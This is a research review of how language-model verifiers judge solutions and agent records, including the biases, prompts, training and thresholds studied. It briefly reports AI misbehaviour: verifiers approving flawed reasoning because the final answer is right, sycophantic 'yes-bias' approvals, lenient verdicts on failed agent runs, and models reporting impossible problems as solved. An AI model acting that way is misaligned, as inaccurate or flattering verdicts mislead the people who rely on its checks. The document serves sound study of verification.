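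Another probe's training data also included flawed solutions that the model had approved, so the probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the model's verdict. The table compares the probe's accuracy with the share of flawed solutions that two Qwen3 models rejected.

| Flaw | Rejected by Qwen3-4B | Probe accuracy, 4B | Rejected by Qwen3-235B | Probe accuracy, 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 88.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 98.1% |
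| Missing premise | 63.0% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Missing reasoning | 13.7% | 65.5% | 37.5% | 70.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 17.2% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

The larger model rejected more flawed solutions of every kind. The difference was about 11 percentage points for circular arguments and missing premises, and about 28 points for the two disputed kinds. These detection rates alone don't show whether the larger model was better at telling sound reasoning from flawed or was just stricter. But they don't support the prediction that better solvers become worse at finding flaws in solutions with right answers.

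The smaller model already contained much of the information about shuffled steps. Qwen3-4B rejected only 17.2% of these solutions, although the probe could identify 84.1% of them. With Qwen3-235B, probe accuracy was 8 points higher and the rejection rate was 33 points higher. The larger model therefore seems to do better mainly because it more often treats the disorder as a fault. However, the probe may detect only that the sentences are out of order, not that the model considers this invalid. For missing premises, the probe did only slightly better than the models' verdicts, so the models probably failed to notice the flaw.

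### Changing the answer and nothing else

The researchers then tested whether the right answer causes the model to approve a flawed solution. They took flawed solutions that a model had approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. In a second version, the model read the original text, but the researchers replaced its internal activity at the answer with the activity recorded for the wrong answer, a technique called activation patching. They did this either in all of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing) or only in the layer where the probe worked best.

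| Model | Approvals reversed by a changed answer | By patching all layers | By patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |

The answer strongly affects the verdict at every model size, but the smallest and largest Qwen3 models depended on it more than the one in between. They may have done so for different reasons, since the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, may not be able to follow the steps, while the largest can easily work out the answer.

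This experiment doesn't show that the right answer had kept the model from detecting the flaw, because a solution with a wrong final answer deserves rejection however good its reasoning is. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B approved a circular simplification of an algebraic expression. After the patch, it rejected the solution because the first coefficient was 22 instead of 21, but still did not object to the circular argument. In another, the model continued to approve the solution and wrote that the answer was correct, although the patch had changed it from 9 to 10. To test whether a right answer hides a flaw from the model, researchers would have to count only the objections that name the flaw.

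Models trained specifically to judge single steps have a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a reward model that scores each step, rejected 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers and faulty reasoning. It detected only 49% of the missing steps. Sun and colleagues suggest its training labels could be responsible. Developers often label a step automatically by having a language model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can recover from a gap or a slip, so a bad step can receive a good label. If this is the cause, training the reward model to judge steps has still tied its judgments to the final answer.

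### The case for solving

Solving ability still matters. On problems of medium difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between verifiers' solving ability and their balanced accuracy. Solutions were counted as correct based only on their final answers, so a verifier could score well by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

The prime-number example shows that a verifier can miss an error if it doesn't solve the problem itself. Qwen2.5-72B accepted GPT-4o's false premise, even though it worked out the right probability in its other review. If it had solved the problem again and compared the answers, it would have caught the error.

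Solving the problem can also lead a verifier to doubt a correct solution, although Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the verifier's own solution in only 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. That share rose with difficulty, as expected if the verifier compares answers.

Doubting an answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as finding it, which may be why Lu and colleagues found smaller verifier gains on factual questions than on mathematics.

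A model's ability to solve a particular problem can still differ from its ability to check a solution to it. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes the link between the two abilities as "strong but incomplete". A mathematics tutor based on GPT-4 solved some problems correctly but couldn't locate the first error in someone else's solution. It failed to solve another problem, which involved a sum of cubes, but correctly confirmed that every step of a given solution was valid. There it only had to follow a formula that someone else had chosen, which is easier than thinking of one.

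The results on MWP-MISTAKE also show a gap between solving problems and detecting mistakes. Singh and colleagues gave models problems with a reasoning chain and asked whether the chain was correct and what the final answer should be. Some errors were made by fixed rules, such as swapping numbers or operations, and others by small models. On chains with rule-based errors from JEEBench, a set of hard problems, o1 gave the right final answer 86% of the time and GPT-4o 38%, but their F1 scores for detecting mistakes were 0.80 and 0.79. On grade-school problems, both models got nearly all the answers right, but o1 scored 0.70 on detection and GPT-4o 0.85.

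Size alone didn't guarantee better detection either. Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters had the same overall F1 score, 0.71.

These scores don't show whether the models lean toward accepting or rejecting chains. The rule-based part of the test had six altered chains for every original. If the altered chains are the positive class, a checker that rejected everything would get an F1 of 0.92, higher than any model's score on that part. A low score for o1 could therefore mean that it missed errors or that it approved shuffled and shortened chains that it considered acceptable.

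### Training one ability and testing the other

If solving and checking were the same ability, training a model in one would improve both equally. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained another copy only to judge its own solutions, half correct and half faulty, and rewarded it for correct verdicts. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps.

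The table shows how accurately each copy judged solutions by a different model, and how many problems it solved on average across six benchmarks.

| Model size | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
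| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The copies trained to check became about as good at solving as those trained to solve. They also wrote much shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens at the largest size, compared with 4,458 for the copies trained to solve. Training to solve barely changed how well the smallest model checked, and it made the middle-sized one worse at checking.

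Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model correspondingly better at checking. That fits the two smaller models but not the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Training that model to solve problems improved its checking by 4.4 points, and training it to check improved its checking by 5.0. The study tested only three sizes, all small by current standards, so it isn't clear whether the two kinds of training would also produce similar gains in larger models or whether this result is an exception.

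Training to check may have improved solving because it was partly training to solve. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right, so a model could earn it by solving the problem and comparing answers. Solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning counted as correct, and the models were not rewarded for rejecting them. These verifiers may well have had the same answer confirmation bias as the others.

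Chen and colleagues tested doubt more directly. They had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue from there. The models trained to check recovered from the mistakes significantly more often than those trained to solve, which did only slightly better than the original models. To recover, a model has to question the steps it was given, and training to solve apparently taught little of that.

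### Human vigilance

Sun and colleagues explain the difference between people and models using a theory from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reasoning serves mainly to exchange arguments with other people. Speakers want to persuade, and a misleading argument can harm listeners who accept it. People have therefore developed what Sperber and others call epistemic vigilance, the habit of judging whether a claim and its source deserve belief. The theory predicts that people will judge others' arguments more strictly than their own.

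A language model rewarded for correct final answers has no comparable experience, because it isn't penalized for accepting a bad argument as long as the answer is right. Sun and colleagues propose that developers create similar incentives for models, but they didn't study training and present the link to rewards as an interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did much better than the older models, and the researchers suspect that some developers have already found a remedy.

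The theory fits well with the finding that people spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, whereas the models wrote more tokens when grading flawed solutions than when solving. It fits people's accuracy less well. They weren't clearly better at grading than at solving, and they judged flawed solutions correctly less often than sound ones. Two thirds of the solutions each person graded were flawed, and participants may have become suspicious of the rest after seeing a few strange ones. A model that grades each solution in a new conversation can't be influenced by earlier ones.

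Human vigilance also depends on the source. The freelancers who judged GPT-4's answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues seem to have been influenced more by their expectation that the model was right than by any general habit of doubt. Such vigilance may be more a response to having been misled before than a fixed human ability.

### Which tasks call for doubt

Checking is sometimes far easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 may take many trial divisions, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. A completed Sudoku grid is likewise easier to check than to fill in. In such cases a quick test shows whether the answer is right, so the verifier needs neither general suspicion nor a solution of its own.

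The baker's problem has no such shortcut. If only the number of bags matters, a capable verifier can do well by solving the problem again. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues supports choosing a verifier that solves such problems reliably. Re-solving fails only when the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator.

Doubt matters most when people will rely on the reasoning itself. A tutor has to notice that a student reached the right number by accident, and an engineer may reuse a method with different values. *EngTrace* (2025) studied flawed steps that models had made on their own while reaching correct answers to engineering problems. A model judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found only 36% of the flawed steps, and 70% of their objections were justified. An expert confirmed seven of 15 objections that the judge raised on its own. Flaws can therefore go unnoticed even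 in solutions that nobody has shuffled or shortened, although this test used one judge in one field.

A checker may also need to doubt the problem itself. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) compares consistent problems with versions made flawed by changing one value or premise. It recommends an answer format that lets the model report a flawed problem, but warns that a format that encourages rejection can also reduce the number of sound problems solved. The models in that work were solving problems, not checking solutions, but a verifier given a flawed problem can likewise either report the contradiction or assume whatever makes the answer work.

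Solving the problem again doesn't show whether a given mathematical proof is correct. The statement to be proved is known from the start, so there is no final answer to compare. A verifier that finds its own proof has shown that the statement is true, but the proof it was asked to check may still contain a gap. The verifier needs enough mathematical ability to understand each step, and it must use that ability to check whether the step follows from what the proof has already stated.

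## Can a checker be made more critical, and at what cost?

Almost any verifier will reject more work if its instructions encourage suspicion. Some changes improve its discrimination between sound and flawed work (d′), while others only lower its criterion (c), so that it rejects work on weaker evidence. Verifiers have discriminated better when they had definitions of the possible errors, described what success would look like before reading the work, or checked one step at a time. General pressure to find fault mostly lowered the criterion.

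### Telling the verifier what to look for

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared three wordings on explanations with planted errors. Each explanation went step by step from an image and a short description of a social situation to a moral judgement. To make each flawed copy, the researchers took a sound explanation and either removed a step that the judgement depended on (an omission), reversed an earlier claim (a contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text (a hallucination).

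With the generic prompt, the judge only had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. With another prompt, which defined the three error types, it had to say which of them, if any, was present. The last prompt also included an instruction to look for a missing premise. The d′ and c values in the table follow from the published rates.

| Prompt | False-alarm rate | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Hallucinations detected | d′, omissions | c, omissions |
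|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Aimed at omissions | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

With the definitions, the judge caught more errors of all three types at the same false-alarm rate, so its discrimination improved. The criterion for omissions fell only because they had become easier to tell apart from sound work. With the prompt aimed at omissions, the judge caught 11 points more of them than with the definitions, but its false-alarm rate rose by 30 points and it missed more of the other errors. Park and colleagues suggest that the judge, primed to look for omissions, applied that category too widely.

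The definitions may help less in practice than in this test. The researchers kept an edited explanation only if a model judge confirmed that it contained the intended error and no other. If that judge worked from similar definitions, the test favours a verifier that is also given definitions. In practice, operators can also define only the errors they expect.

The same study also tested the effect of suspicion without such guidance. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. When the explanation's final judgement matched the accepted answer, 4% reported an error in sound explanations and 55% reported one in explanations with a contradiction. When the final judgement was wrong, these shares rose to 27% and 82%. A doubtful conclusion therefore made people more critical but no better at telling good reasoning from bad, as discrimination fell from about 1.9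 to 1.5.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

In Jin and Chen's code-review experiment, the short prompt allowed only a yes or no, while the longest also required an explanation and a corrected program after every "no". The table shows the results for 164 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with d′ and c again calculated from the rates.

| Verifier | Detection, short → long | False alarms, short → long | d′ | c |
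|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.6 → 2.1 | −0.7 → −1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% → 99.4% | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.6 → 2.9 | −0.7 → −1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% → 94.5% | 25.6% → 34.1% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.4 → −0.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% → 95.1% | 35.9% → 48.8% | 1.9 → 1.7 | −0.6 → −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% → 93.9% | 57.3% → 84.1% | 0.8 → 0.5 | −0.6 → −1.3 |

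The criterion fell for all five models, but only Claude's discrimination improved. That improvement comes from detecting three more bugs. GPT-4o missed no bugs with the long prompt, so its values depend on the usual correction for a perfect detection rate. Gemini's shift in criterion could be due to chance. In a later experiment with the long prompt, the false-alarm rate was 25.0%, about the same as with the short prompt. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had also found that more complex prompts led models to reject more correct code.

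Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for wrongly rejecting programs, according to the fault each explanation alleged. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model added a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

These claims are testable, so the researchers built a filter. When the model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o derives from the task. The verdict changes to "yes" if both pass and behave alike, because the fix was unnecessary, or if only the original passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and the model may judge again, at most twice.

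The filter cut false alarms on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, averaged over the five models. For Llama-3.1-8B, they fell from 82.3% to 27.4% while false acceptances rose only from 4.9% to 6.1%, which raises d′ from about 0.7 to 2.1. A real gain in discrimination is plausible, because running code provides evidence that reading it doesn't. But the benchmark's tests are close to an answer key, and a team that has such tests could run them without a model. The filter also never changes an acceptance, so it can't find a bug that the verifier missed.

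### Strict and lenient personas

A simpler way to influence a verifier is to give it a persona. Laddha and colleagues tested five of their small judges with six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one meant to forgive errors and give partial credit. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, short verdict | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
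| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, short verdict | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, with reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, short verdict | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, short verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |

The largest losses were 11.9 points for Phi-4-mini with the strict persona and 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B with the lenient one. The researchers think that the lenient Llama judged whether an attempt was reasonable instead of whether it was right, and that the strict Phi-4-mini abandoned correct verdicts as it reasoned. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about 1 point across the six personas when it answered immediately and by nearly 12 when it reasoned first. A longer explanation gives a persona more opportunity to influence the verdict.

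Qwen3-14B's overall accuracy barely changed, but its threshold may still have shifted, because gains on correct solutions can offset losses on faulty ones. All the judges also had the reference answer, which leaves a capable judge little room for interpretation. Qwen3-4B became more accurate with both the strict and the lenient persona, so strictness can't explain its improvement. None of these results shows that a strict persona improves discrimination, and using one is a risk with weaker judges.

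A developer can also change the threshold by accident. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study, an earlier audit and repair in the same conversation made the verifiers more lenient. A developer who wants consistent strictness should therefore start each check in a new conversation.

### Describing success before reading the work

Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing in the text is false. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, address this by having the verifier decide what it expects to see before it reads the work. Among models that judge records of agents using websites and desktop programs, they found the same leniency that *OSReward* reported. In 14 model settings, the verifiers accepted 80–96% of the successful runs but detected only 34–78% of the failures.

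Their method, self-grounded verification, has two steps:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, but not the agent's actions. It describes what a successful run would involve.
2. The model receives its own description along with the task and the full record. It reasons about the record and labels it a success, a partial success or a failure. A partial success counts as a failure.

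Suppose an agent is asked to buy the cheapest product of some kind, and it searches for the product and buys the first result. An ordinary verifier tends to accept this and write a justification for it. A verifier that has already written that the agent should sort the results by price can detect that this step is missing.

| Verifier | Successes accepted, before → after | Failures detected, before → after | d′ | c |
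|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% → 90% | 34% → 51% | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.1 → 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% → 92% | 40% → 65% | 1.5 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 55% → 76% | 1.7 → 1.9 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 86% → 85% | 78% → 87% | 1.9 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 0.0 |

By the formulas, the criterion fell in all 14 settings, by 0.3 on average. Discrimination (d′) rose in 13 of them, and the average change was 0.2. The method therefore makes verifiers stricter and somewhat better at telling success from failure, although for Gemini 2.5 Lite only the criterion changed. The published rates are given as whole percentages, so small changes in d′ are uncertain.

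Other remedies detected fewer failures. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the two-step method accepted 84% of successes and detected 71% of failures. A verifier given evaluation criteria that people wrote for that benchmark accepted 83% of successes but detected only 53% of failures. A majority vote over several verdicts detected 48%. Voting can't help much when a single verdict on a failed run is right only about half the time, because the majority will often be wrong too.

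Some of the new false alarms are debatable. The scripts that define success in these benchmarks check only part of the outcome, so an agent that buys the first result passes if that product happens to be the cheapest. If the verifier rejects the purchase because the agent never compared prices, that counts as a false alarm. The method still depends on the quality of the description, although Andrade and colleagues report that moderate errors in it did little harm.

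### Checking one step at a time

A verifier that reads a whole solution at once may pass over a step that it could have checked on its own. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues divide the work as follows:

1. Split the solution into statements, and link each one to the statements it depends on. The links form a graph without loops, so no statement can support itself.
2. Put the statements in an order in which each comes after everything it depends on.
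3. Have the model check each statement, given only earlier statements that have already passed.
4. Stop at the first statement that fails, and accept the solution only if none does.

In the baker's problem, step 2 depends on the wording of the problem and on step 1. The verifier would see that three trays make 72 rolls, that the baker gives away a quarter of the rolls, and that the solution calculates this as a quarter of 24. It would have nothing else to check, so the mismatch would be harder to overlook.

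The researchers tested this on sums arranged in a triangle. The first row contains four-digit numbers, and each later row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row before it, until one number remains. Half of the triangles contained one wrong digit. On triangles with eight starting numbers, which have 28 additions, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately. With two starting numbers, and so one addition, it scored 99.6 and 98.7 respectively. The model could clearly check a single addition, but it missed errors in the long triangles even though its reviews appeared to go through every line as instructed.

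Ordinary solutions don't divide so neatly, so for ProcessBench the researchers treated each paragraph as one unit and showed the model all the earlier paragraphs, which made the graph a simple sequence. The table covers the subset with olympiad problems. An error counts as found only if the verifier identifies the first faulty step.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted, whole → by paragraph | First error found, whole → by paragraph |
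|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% → 74.9% | 25.4% → 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0% → 79.9% | 22.4% → 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.5% → 84.0% | 33.7% → 49.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0% → 64.6% | 30.9% → 57.0% |

The smallest model improved on both faulty and correct solutions, which a change of threshold can't explain. The two larger Qwen models gained much more on faulty solutions than they lost on correct ones. Llama gained 26 points on faulty solutions and lost 25 on correct ones, so the average of its two rates hardly changed. Its F1 score rose from 46.0 to 60.5 because, for the same average, F1 is higher when the two rates are closer together.

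Checking by paragraph should raise more false alarms because every step, like every condition in a checking program, is another chance to reject sound work. It also takes more computation. For a correct seven-paragraph solution, the model reads 28 paragraphs in total instead of seven. Fang and colleagues took the whole-solution results from the published ProcessBench leaderboard and didn't give that method the same number of calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

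### Scores instead of verdicts

When a verifier answers yes or no, the operator cannot see the threshold it uses. If it gives the probability of a fault instead, the operator can choose the threshold and change it later without rewriting the instructions. For example, a verifier might assign a 15% probability of a fault to one solution and 45% to another. Asked for a yes or no, it would probably accept both, but an operator who set the threshold at 30% would reject the second. Kiyani and colleagues used scores of this kind to send only the unclear cases to a stronger check.

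Moving the threshold on a given set of scores can't improve discrimination. A score is more useful than a yes/no verdict only if it captures differences that the verdict leaves out. Andrade and colleagues found some evidence of this when they used three labels instead of two. On VisualWebArena, both formats accepted 90% of the successes, but adding a "partial success" label raised detection of failures from 36% to 47%. On the desktop tasks of OSWorld, the extra label raised detection by only 2 points and lowered acceptance of successes by 2.

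Another way to get a score is to repeat the check and count the objections. Park and colleagues ran a verifier five times on each of 50 explanations with an omission. It detected the omission in 28.4% of the runs. If the runs had been independent, about 81% of the omissions would have been caught at least once, but only 42% were. The verifier kept missing the same ones, so requiring fewer objections to reject an explanation would recover few of them. Pooling different models, as Jain and colleagues did with their minority veto, can help more because the models' mistakes overlap less. For the same reason, a verifier from an unrelated model family is better for checking a strong generator than one from the generator's own family.

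### Training and steering

The best-known attempt to train a critic is OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a model that wrote critiques of code. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, and the model was rewarded for critiques that human raters preferred. The researchers could then favour longer critiques among several candidates, which worked like lowering the threshold for reporting a bug, since longer critiques named more real bugs but also more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist, so together they were better at telling real bugs from invented ones.

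Later systems have faced the same choice. Trębacz and colleagues accepted some missed bugs to get fewer false alarms. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, critics did improve discrimination, but only with judges that tested the critics' claims.

Steering vectors, which reduced sycophantic failures in *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, could also change a verifier's strictness without new training or instructions. But a drop in one kind of error doesn't show that the verifier has become better at telling faulty solutions from sound ones. A vector that pushes every review towards rejection by the same amount only moves the threshold. To improve discrimination, it would have to push faulty solutions further towards rejection than sound ones. A lower threshold for rejection could still be useful where a model detects a flaw but doesn't object, as Qwen3-4B seemed to do with shuffled steps.

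### When extra suspicion pays

Whether a stricter verifier is worth having depends on the share of faulty work, p, the cost of a missed fault, M, and the cost of a false alarm, A. If a change raises the detection rate by ΔD and the false-alarm rate by ΔF, it saves p × ΔD × M per solution and costs (1 − p) × ΔF × A. Leaving aside the price of the check itself, the change pays if

M ÷ A > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [ΔF ÷ ΔD]

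The table applies this to the methods above. Each entry is how many times worse a missed fault must be than a false alarm for the change to be worthwhile.

| Change | Half of the work faulty | One in five faulty | One in twenty faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o must explain and fix code | 19 | 77 | 366 |
| Prompt aimed at omissions instead of definitions, omissions only | 2.7 | 11 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B checks by paragraph | 1.0 | 3.9 | 18 |
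| Gemini 2.5 Flash describes success first | 0.3 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini describes success first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

With longer instructions, GPT-4o caught four more bugs on HumanEval but rejected 77 more correct programs. That might be acceptable for pacemaker software, but not for everyday code. Adding definitions to the generic prompt is worthwhile however missed faults are weighed against false alarms, because it caught more faults with no additional false alarms. The prompt aimed at omissions is worthwhile only if omissions are the main concern. If the three error types were equally common, it would detect 84% of all faults, compared with 92% for the prompt with definitions, and raise more false alarms.

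The best threshold follows from the same quantities. For a verifier with discrimination d′, it is

c = ln[(1 − p)A ÷ (pM)] ÷ d′

If one solution in five is faulty and d′ is 1.5, the best criterion is 0.92 when both errors are equally bad, as calculated earlier. It is 0 when a missed fault is four times as bad as a false alarm, and −1.07 when it is twenty times as bad. At −1.07, the verifier catches about 97% of faulty solutions but rejects about 63% of sound ones, even though this is its best setting. With a d′ of 3, the best setting would catch 98% and reject only 17%. When missed faults are much worse than false alarms, better discrimination mainly reduces false alarms.

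Those false alarms also affect how people treat the objections. If one solution in five has an omission and there are no other faults, half of the objections are justified under the prompt with definitions, but only 31% are under the prompt aimed at omissions. If one in twenty has an omission, the shares fall to 17% and 9%. A reviewer who finds that ten of eleven objections are wrong may stop reading them, and would then catch none of the omissions the checker finds.

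How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on what happens next. Andrade and colleagues had verifiers supervise a web agent as it worked, and a rejection sent the agent back to try again. The agent completed 45% of the VisualWebArena tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with the two-step method. The two-step verifier wrongly objected in 7.4% of the tasks, but in most of these the agent only double-checked its work and still succeeded. Wrong objections turned a success into a failure in 0.8% of the tasks, while justified ones turned a failure into a success in 10%. The two-step method used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier, so the main drawback of a more critical verifier in this setting was the extra computation.
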